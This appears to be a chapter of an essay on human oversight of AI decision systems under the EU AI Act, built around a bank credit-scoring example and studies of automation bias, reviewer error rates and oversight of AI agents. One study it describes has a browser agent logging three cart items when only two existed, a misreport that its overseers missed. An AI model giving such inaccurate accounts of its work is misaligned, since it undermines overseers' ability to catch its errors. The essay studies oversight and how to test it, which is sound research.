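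The FDA has also addressed the objection that algorithms, unlike aspirin, keep changing. Its guidance on AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, lets manufacturers submit a plan that describes future changes, how they will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

Neither regime was designed for someone in the refused applicant's position. The bank guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a bank can profit from a model that wrongly refuses a few good borrowers. A medical trial measures benefits and harms to patients, who can usually get a second opinion and decline the treatment. The applicant cannot decline the bank's decision, and a second bank may have bought the same model.

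## Whether people can oversee a model they cannot see into

Since the applicant cannot decline the bank's decision, they depend heavily on the loan officer to notice when the score is wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that officers with suitable tools and training can do this. Experiments suggest that people often miss a model's mistakes and also overrule it when it is right, although the results vary widely by task.

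### What an overseer needs

As Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and a person can do that effectively only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can change what happens. The loan officer has this power if the bank acts on overrides, but not if it ignores them by default.
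- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control.** The person can pay attention, decide and act on the decision. An exhausted officer may lack this, and so may one whose work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, and not only to clear the queue or please a manager.

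Opacity mainly damages epistemic access, because an officer can press the override button without understanding how the model works. But Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to do the job. An officer who knows that the model does badly with short credit histories, and sees that an applicant has one, may know enough to re-examine the application.

Opacity can also affect an officer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding if they think they could not explain their decision. An officer who distrusts an opaque score faces this problem because they have nothing specific to write down.

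Making the model readable would not meet the other conditions for oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they lacked causal power as well as knowledge, because they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

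According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets all of the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. The bank therefore cannot fairly blame its officers for missing a bad score if it gives them no way to recognise one.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, in which the reviewer must tell wrong outputs from right ones. A reviewer can fail by missing an error or by overturning a correct output, and the second failure is easy to underestimate.

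Suppose the bank's model makes 10,000 credit decisions and gets 300 wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions:

- Errors fixed: 60% of 300 = 180
- Correct decisions broken: 5% of 9,700 = 485

The bank ends up with 605 wrong decisions, about twice as many as without the reviewer, even though the reviewer catches most of the errors and is wrong about only one correct decision in twenty.

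To find the break-even point, let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns. For each decision, review removes *c* × *e* errors on average and adds *f* × (1 − *e*). It reduces the total only if

f < c × e / (1 − e).

With the numbers above, the limit is 0.6 × 0.03 / 0.97, or about 1.9%. The limit falls as the model improves, even if the reviewer still catches 60% of its errors:

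| Model's error rate | Share of correct outputs the reviewer can overturn before errors increase |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 3% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% |

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary medical system that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while doctors diagnose 80% correctly. A doctor who followed their own diagnosis at every disagreement would still be right only 80% of the time, so the system would add nothing. To do better than the system alone, the doctor has to know when to overrule it.

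A reviewer could also overrule the model less often. Signal detection theory, as described in the encyclopedia OECS, separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before acting. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the evidence of error follows two equally wide bell curves, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. On that assumption, the best this reviewer could do by overruling less often is to fix about 57 errors and turn about 26 correct decisions into errors, which would leave the bank with about 270 errors instead of 300. A much larger improvement would require a reviewer who is better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

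The break-even rule counts all errors equally. If each error the reviewer fixes would have done *k* times as much harm as each one the reviewer introduces, the limit is *k* times higher. The reviewer in the example breaks even when *k* is about 2.7. A hospital might reasonably accept several unnecessary scans to find one missed cancer. It is harder to agree on *k* in lending, because the bank loses money when it grants a loan it should have refused, but the applicant is harmed when the bank refuses a loan it should have granted.

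Errors are also harder to define. A score of 0.12 means that about 12 in 100 such applicants are expected to default, so it is not wrong just because one applicant repays. The clearest errors are wrong inputs, such as someone else's default on the file, and missing facts, such as the applicant's new job. An officer can find both without understanding the model's 500 trees.

An officer is much less likely to notice that the model overstates the risk for a whole group, because each score looks normal by itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not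 tell how the model performed overall.

### What people do with wrong advice

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stressed that people keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people could not reliably do what any of the three approaches required.

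People sometimes trust a model too much and sometimes too little. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges regularly departed from risk scores, often by detaining defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their system's erroneous scores.

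Green's larger worry was that a human reviewer makes a bad algorithm look acceptable, so agencies adopt it and then blame the reviewer when it fails. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm.

One of the clearest experiments on automation bias came out in 2023. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

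| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were invented, no patient's care depended on the ratings, and real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic. If we treat the right-hand column as a catch rate, though, the break-even rule is strict. With a model that errs 3% of the time, the most experienced group could overturn at most 1.4% of its correct outputs, and the least experienced group 0.6%.

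Experience seems to protect people better on some tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans, including some on which the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable with or without it.

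People can also be misled when an AI gives no warning. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. At the bank, an officer who gets used to warnings about unusual applicants may look less carefully at files without one.

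Some of this deference has little to do with machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their diagnoses about equally. A loan officer might defer to a senior colleague's mistaken opinion as readily as to a model's.

### Where people and AI work well together

Most of these experiments planted errors to see whether people would catch them. A fairer test of whether to keep a reviewer also counts the cases the model got right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task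 and to lose when the AI was better, as one would expect from the break-even rule.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI that covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of their work. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, so the problem has persisted with more capable AI, at least in these experiments.

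The bank needs more than an average like this to decide whether to keep its officers. Under the AI Act, oversight is meant to reduce serious harm, and a reviewer could lower average accuracy slightly while preventing a few disasters. The results also varied widely between experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison does not show causation.

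Trials in which doctors worked with AI have had mixed results. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists who read mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. In another trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model since superseded, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

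Sánchez suggests that the difference may lie in how easily a person can check the output. A radiologist can look at the spot that the AI has marked, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Neither trial tested this explanation, but it fits the bank's problem. The officer can check whether the applicant really paid late in March, but would need a better way of predicting defaults than the model's to check whether 12% is the right estimate.

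### Whether seeing inside the model helps

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments that tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. The 3,800 participants predicted the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a readable formula with the weight of each feature, and others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two features or eight. Everyone got the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the presentation differed.

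People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they were no better at following the model when it was right. The last two apartments in the first experiment were unusual in having more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the formula corrected these prices less than people who could not.

The likely reason was information overload. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of the readable formula almost disappeared. The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so trained loan officers might do better with a scorecard. But the result weakens the case for interpretable models as an aid to oversight. People overseeing a model they can follow still need a screen that directs their attention to the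 cases where it is likely to fail.

Experiments on post hoc explanations have produced mixed results. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, summarises three of them. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that showing people which features mattered had the same effect, but that explanations using similar examples improved their decisions. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source they could check or noticed an inconsistency in the explanation.

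These results suggest that the bank statement would help the loan officer more than the SHAP chart. The explanation "Two late payments raised the score" is more useful if it links to the payments, because the officer can then find out that one of them was on time. The chart alone may only make the score more persuasive. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

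### What the employer wants

The experiment closest to the bank's situation concerned people's intentions more than their knowledge. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from AI systems, one designed to reduce bias and one not, while others received none. According to the EDPS, the professionals showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

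A bank officer may see exactly why a score disadvantages young applicants and still approve the refusal because the bank wants fewer defaults. A clearer view of the model would not fix this. Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, Robodebt, failed in a similar way between 2016 and 2019. Staff were supposed to review debt notices before they went out, but their managers' targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy, and many staff approved them without a proper check.

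### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, so people have more to check than a single score. A bank might have an agent collect an applicant's documents, search company registers and prepare a report. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the results, and that developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions beforehand. On this view, people have to supervise an agent while it works.

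Showing people a model's steps does not necessarily help them oversee it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 people. In the first, participants and the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and they got it wrong in ten of twelve completed attempts. The agent's record of its actions was long and repetitive, and people missed small errors with large effects. One participant believed a log entry that three items were in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

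The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These figures are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but the reasons people gave are still informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

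*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, points to a weakness in the research as a whole: much of it is purely conceptual, and most of the rest uses artificial checking tasks. A loan officer who has worked with the same model for two years, knows the local employers and can phone the applicant might do better than these experiments suggest, or might do worse because they have stopped paying attention.

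### What improves review

The bank could make its officers decide before they see the score. In the third of the apartment experiments, participants predicted the price before and after seeing the model, and those with a readable formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. But people who decide first can still defer to the model afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* followed trainee radiologists who rated mammograms before seeing the AI's output. Some then changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

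Reviewing only selected cases makes a larger difference. Suppose software flags 1,000 of the 10,000 credit decisions as doubtful, and these include 200 of the 300 errors. The error rate among the flagged cases is 20%, so a reviewer who catches 60% of errors can overturn up to 15% of the correct decisions in that group before adding more errors than they remove. The reviewer from the earlier example would fix 120 errors and break 40 correct decisions, reducing the total from 300 errors to 220. If the same person reviewed all 10,000 decisions, the total would rise to 605.

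The other 100 errors would never reach a person, so the choice of cases matters as much as the choice of reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, makes this point about a text-labelling system but did not test reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food benefit cases, in which AI flagged possible errors and staff also reviewed some of the unflagged cases. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions met the target when AI detected every error it could in principle find, and 25 did when it detected 60% of them. The number fell to 24 when staff corrected fewer of the flagged errors, because nobody looked at a flagged case a second time.

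The evidence that training helps is weaker than its popularity suggests. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received language-model advice that contained deliberate errors in half of its written cases, and it reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the doctors from the errors. The EDPS cites research in which people showed less automation bias after experiencing the system's failures during training, which suggests that officers should practise on bad scores instead of only hearing about them.

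People who oversee a model may also need to practise working without it. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the drop. If the endoscopists did lose skill, officers who always see a model's score may also slowly get worse at judging applications themselves.

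Reviewers also need enough time. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to regrade every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know what their role was and where the AI tended to fail. The workshops did not measure how many more errors people would have caught with a lighter load, so they do not show what the limit should be. But a bank that allows 15 seconds per application can hardly expect reviewers to do more than sign off on the model's decisions.

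Another AI system could do some of the checking. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An AI reviewer might miss similar omissions at the bank, where the fact that should change a decision, such as the new job, is often not on the file. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the break-even rule cannot show whether such a reviewer would do more good than harm.

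### How to tell whether oversight works

A regulator could assess the bank's oversight with a checklist or by testing its officers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives sample checklist questions, such as whether the overseer has heard about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button, but warns that an organisation can tick every box without reducing any risk. The reviewer who doubled the bank's errors could have passed such a checklist.

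In a performance trial, the bank would count the errors its officers caught and the correct outputs they overturned. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, calls for such a test for every high-risk application. The trial would give the bank the two numbers needed for the break-even rule, but it would require many cases. To estimate a catch rate near 60% to within ten percentage points, the bank would need about 90 wrong outputs, or about 3,000 ordinary cases at an error rate of 3%. Even if officers overturned no correct outputs, the bank would need about 160 correct outputs to be 95% confident that the false-override rate is below 1.9%.

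The bank can save time by planting errors, such as adding another person's default to a file. But people watch less carefully when errors are rare, so a trial full of errors may overstate how many they catch in ordinary work. Planted mistakes in the data also don't show whether officers would recognise an unfair score, because fairness has several definitions and a decision cannot always satisfy all of them. And a result may not apply to another branch, a new version of the model or a busier month. The researchers who compared the two approaches suggest combining them, for instance by running a trial when the answers to a checklist are unclear.

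How often officers agree with the model is a simpler measure, but it is not very informative by itself. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence in 95% of cases. That could be because they trusted it blindly or because the tool was good. The reviewer in the credit example agrees with the model 93% of the time and still makes the results much worse.

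In a paper published in September 2025, the EDPS gives practical advice rather than a legal interpretation. It advises organisations to give overseers enough time, train them on examples of failure, and make sure they can override the system without fearing for their jobs. It also recommends that outside auditors examine how much overseers rely on the system and whether they would do better to judge each case before seeing its output. Where there are too many decisions to review individually, it suggests that people check a representative sample, with more checks on risky or uncertain cases. But sampling finds harm only after it has happened, and it doesn't help applicants whose files aren't selected.

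For important decisions, the EDPS suggests a second reviewer, who can either check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case without knowing the first decision, to avoid being influenced by it. To keep reviewers alert, it recommends a method used for airport baggage screeners, in which software occasionally inserts a fictional weapon into an X-ray image and then tells the screeners whether they caught it. The bank could similarly plant a few false files each month, which would also give it a running estimate of how often its officers catch them.

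The EDPS also mentions the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposals for building distrust of overseers into institutions. The EDPS warns that a reviewer cannot make up for a system that is unreliable or violates people's rights, and calls for standard measures of how well oversight works. Without such measures, applicants may be reassured for no good reason. According to In-Mind, many studies have found that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, and this can be true even if the human changes nothing.

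## Two readings of the duties: distrust of AI and preserved human agency

How well a loan officer oversees a credit model depends partly on what the oversight is for. On the distrust reading, the officer is there because nobody should rely on the model, or on the vendor and the bank that profit from it, without checks. On the agency reading, the officer is there because a person should decide whether someone gets a loan and answer for that decision, however good the model is. The AI Act uses neither label, and parts of its text can be cited for each reading.

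### The case for distrust

People do not monitor something they trust, and some philosophers build this idea into their definition of trust. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes an account by Ferrario and colleagues, on which doctors trust a medical AI system when they rely on it without monitoring it or otherwise gathering further information about its abilities. On this definition, a bank that monitors its model as the AI Act requires does not trust it.

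Loan applicants have good reasons to want a safeguard, since they cannot inspect the model and both the vendor and the bank profit from it. Good test results only partly address these concerns, because the vendor usually chooses the tests.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's argument that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and fixed terms of office all assume that officials may be incompetent or corrupt, and citizens can trust officials because these safeguards exist. Laux also quotes John Braithwaite's example of the jury, in which having twelve members instead of one guards against the chance that some are corruptible.

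Laux directs this distrust mainly at the human overseers rather than the AI, and on this view they need oversight too. They may lack the skill to recognise a model's mistakes, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many do. They may also have bad incentives. For example, a loan officer may want to clear the queue, or an auditor may want the vendor's business again next year.

The right safeguards depend partly on when an overseer acts. First-degree overseers can influence a decision before it is made, as the loan officer does by approving an application despite a bad score. Second-degree overseers can only correct a decision afterwards, as a senior officer does by reopening a refusal. Laux's example of the second kind is Meta's Oversight Board, which in 2022 restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Facebook's partly automated system had removed. In a fully automated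 system, people can influence decisions beforehand only through its design, such as by setting a threshold. The managers who chose the bank's 8% limit have probably affected more applicants than any single officer.

Sztompka listed twelve ways democracies institutionalise distrust, and Laux condenses them into six principles for AI oversight. The principles are mainly meant for public authorities, but a bank could adopt its own versions.

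| Principle | What it guards against | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Overseers who cannot do the job | Test whether officers catch bad scores before relying on them |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors who grow too close to the firms they check | Change its outside auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | One person's bias or bad motives | Have three people decide disputed refusals |
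| Limited competence of institutions (limits on their powers) | An overseer whom nobody can challenge | Have a second auditor check the first one's findings |
| Justiciability and accountability | Overseers who face no consequences | Let applicants appeal, and make negligent reviewers liable |
| Transparency | Oversight that exists only on paper | Publish how its officers review scores and how well they did in tests |

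These principles can conflict. A new auditor is harder for the vendor to influence but has to learn the model from scratch. Groups can also amplify their members' errors instead of cancelling them out. Laux doubts that the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches pools judgment well, since two people are almost always too few, and suggests that it may guard against bad incentives instead. But because both people have to confirm a match, the second can still stop a false match that the first missed, though the pair will also reject more true ones.

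Laux wants to build distrust into institutions, whereas Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, defend it as an attitude. They imagine a health insurer that scores people's risk of illness and raises premiums for those it rates as high-risk. A customer may be right to distrust the system even if independent agencies have certified it. The insurer earns more when it overestimates risks, the customer can see little of how the scoring works, and perhaps no machine should make such a decision. The customer distrusts the insurer's use of the system, and could still consistently trust the system to do the task it was trained for.

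Paaßen and colleagues also borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risks, which people take through their own decisions, and dangers, which come from outside. The bank takes a risk by using the model, but an applicant who had no say in its use faces a danger. Asking the applicant to trust the model therefore makes little sense, because people give trust when they choose to take a risk.

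Some distrust may be necessary for oversight, since an officer who does not expect failures is unlikely to look for them. But psychologists have found that people in a distrustful frame of mind tend to reject correct information, even though they do better in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail. A distrustful officer might catch more bad scores but also overturn more good ones. Distrust also does little to help people who cannot act on it, such as an applicant who needs the loan.

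Paaßen and colleagues argue that distrust can be a way for people to assert their autonomy against automation. Their argument therefore depends partly on autonomy, the value that the agency reading puts first.

### Whether people can trust or distrust a model

The distrust reading seems to assume that people can trust or distrust a model. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but not trust it. We are disappointed when a lift breaks down, but we feel betrayed when a friend reveals our secret, because we expected the friend to care about us or to honour a commitment. An AI system has no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility, so it cannot betray anyone. Ryan illustrates the difference with a sexist employer who treats female staff well only for fear of legal sanctions. The staff can rely on the employer's behaviour without trusting the employer.

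Ryan criticised the 2019 ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI for applying the word "trustworthy" to the technology as well as to the people and organisations behind it. He worries that this diverts responsibility from those people and organisations. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

Zanotti and colleagues want to keep the word "trustworthy" because "reliable" covers too little. A system that detects skin cancer could do very well in tests and still fail patients with dark skin if the data included too few of them. The guidelines also require fairness, transparency and respect for autonomy, and "trustworthy" can cover all of these. Zanotti and colleagues propose a separate notion of trust for AI, without claiming that AI has motives. It resembles trust between people in that it requires more than reliability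 alone and matters because the person who trusts is vulnerable.

Zanotti and colleagues count human oversight among the things that make an AI system trustworthy, so on their view people can oversee a system and still trust it. If Ryan is right, not trusting a model is no criticism of it. Durán and Pozzi point out that distrust, unlike a lack of trust, involves moral criticism, and it is hard to see how a model made of 500 decision trees could deserve that. The distrust reading is therefore more convincing as a claim about distrust of people, such as the vendor who chose the data, the managers who set the limit and the officer who checks the scores.

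### The case for agency

Even if the credit model were as accurate as any lender could hope, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept, which facts should count and when to make an exception. On the agency reading, a person should make these choices and be able to defend them to the applicant. A loan officer who only reports that the computer refused the loan has neither made these choices nor defended them, even if the refusal was correct.

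The structure of the 2019 guidelines supports this reading. Their first principle is respect for human autonomy, which means that people who interact with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves". Preventing harm is a separate principle. The guidelines then derive seven requirements from their principles, starting with "human agency and oversight", followed by technical robustness and safety. If the expert group had seen oversight only as a precaution against faulty systems, it could have put it under safety. But the guidelines also state that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Testing can make up for missing oversight only if the two share a purpose, and that purpose cannot be human agency, because testing does not put a person in charge of a decision.

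The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty from the Council of Europe, also protects autonomy. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and it opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. Article 7 requires countries that join to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy when people develop and use AI. Article 8 requires transparency and oversight tailored to the context and the risks. It does not specify that a human must oversee each system, so inspections by a regulator could presumably count as oversight. The convention therefore supports the agency reading's concern for autonomy more clearly than it supports involving a person in every decision.

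Neither text explains in detail what people must do to remain the authors of a decision. Philosophers have developed an answer in the debate about autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that it takes more than a human presence. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but not in control. They propose two necessary conditions:

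- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking explains why a model can have an excellent record and still be out of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but only by detecting snow, because most wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A credit model that relies on postcodes could similarly misjudge a creditworthy borrower who moves to a poor district. The bank's reason for refusing people is that they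 are unlikely to repay, but the model would be responding to their postcode.

Tracing fails when the people who understand a system are not the ones who feel responsible for it. In a military example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the bank, the vendor's engineers might know that the model misjudges recent immigrants but consider refusals the bank's responsibility, while the officer who signs the refusals might never have heard of the problem. Naming that officer as responsible would not help, because the officer would still not know about it.

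Neither condition rules out machine learning or requires a person to approve every decision. People can control a system from a distance, for instance by restricting it to cases it handles well, so the theory does not show that the bank needs an officer for each loan. It also leaves open how much an officer must understand. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) notes that the framework is intentionally vague about whether someone must know a system's inner logic or only how it typically behaves. The lenient and strict readings of "interpret" in the AI Act differ on the same question.

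Kozlovski also distinguishes three senses of responsibility. A bank officer might deserve blame for a refusal (accountability), be able to explain or justify it (answerability), or have expressed their own values through it (attributability). A bank can assign someone the blame for an opaque model's results, but that person still cannot explain them. Answerability matters most on the agency reading, because the applicant wants someone who can give reasons and reconsider them.

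The officer can also lose agency in less obvious ways. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* lists deskilling, over-reliance and automation bias as threats to people's competence to make decisions. An officer who has lost the skill to judge applications may sign refusals without making the decisions behind them.

Opacity can also harm the agency of the person judged. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opaque algorithms involved in life-changing decisions can stop people from effectively shaping their lives according to their own goals and preferences. The argument builds on the value of causal explanations. An applicant who learns that two late payments caused the refusal can pay on time and apply again, but without an explanation they can only guess what to change, even if the refusal was right. The same concern arises in medicine, where autonomy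 underlies informed consent. *High-reward, high-risk technologies* warns that black boxes can impair the autonomy of the people whose data they process. Lara Sánchez (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity in principle erodes autonomy, but argues that a lack of explanation may sometimes be justified.

Vaassen's argument supports transparency more than oversight. If a bank uses a published scorecard to refuse applicants automatically, they can still see what caused the refusal. An officer who refuses an applicant on a hunch, without giving reasons, leaves them no better off than an opaque model would. The agency reading therefore requires both that a person make the decision and that the applicant be able to respond to it, and the bank could meet either requirement without the other.

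### Two plainer explanations

Lawmakers may have intended human oversight as an ordinary safety precaution. The AI Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, with technical standards, conformity assessments and the CE mark that also appears on toys and lifts. EU rules require most machines to have an emergency stop. This requirement does not reflect moral distrust of machines, and people do not think it makes the operator of a saw the author of what it cuts. The "stop" button in Article 14 of the AI Act may be the same kind of precaution. If so, oversight is a last protection against risks that design and testing have not removed. Unlike a twelve-person jury, it guards against faults but not people's motives.

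Oversight may also help win public acceptance of AI. Article 1 of the AI Act lists promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the Act's purposes. Laux explains that regulators can treat trust as an end in itself, because people who trust a technology are more likely to use it and so bring about its supposed economic and social benefits. Laux cites research by Aoki (2021) suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more if they learn that a human is in the loop.

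If human oversight does not work, this trust is misplaced and may harm the people who hold it. An applicant who believes that an officer has carefully reviewed a refusal may not look for mistakes in their file. Companies also have an incentive to exaggerate human involvement. Laux mentions chatbots that imitate the pauses and tics of human speech, and argues that organisations should disclose whether human involvement is real and how well overseers perform in tests.

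### How the explanations fit the texts

The product-safety explanation fits Article 14 of the AI Act best, because the article's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Laux complained that the 2021 draft did not explain why biometric matches need two people to check them. Recital 73 of the final Act justifies the requirement by the significant consequences of an incorrect match, which is also a concern about harm.

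But safety does not easily explain why overseers must be able to disregard or override the output "in any particular situation". During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed that people should not interfere with a system if this would increase risks or worsen its performance. The final Article 14 contains no such exception. A law concerned only with safety might have kept it, since reviewers can add more errors than they remove. The omission is only weak evidence of a purpose beyond safety, because legislators may have thought the exception unworkable, given that an overseer often cannot know in advance whether stepping in will help.

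Article 14's stated aim also allows the agency reading, because it includes reducing risks to fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights begins with human dignity. If having a machine decide about someone violates their dignity, then human involvement reduces a risk to fundamental rights even when the machine is accurate. If dignity requires only fair and accurate treatment, this wording does not support the agency reading. Article 14 does not settle which view of dignity is right.

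Recitals in the AI Act support the agency reading more directly. Recital 61 states that AI may support judges but that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity", without making this depend on how good the AI is. Recital 27 repeats the 2019 guidelines' view of AI as a tool that people can control and that respects dignity and personal autonomy. Article 22 of the GDPR also fits this reading, because its protections apply however accurate the automated decision is. But the GDPR's recital 71 also mentions errors and discrimination, so protection from bad decisions was at least part of the aim.

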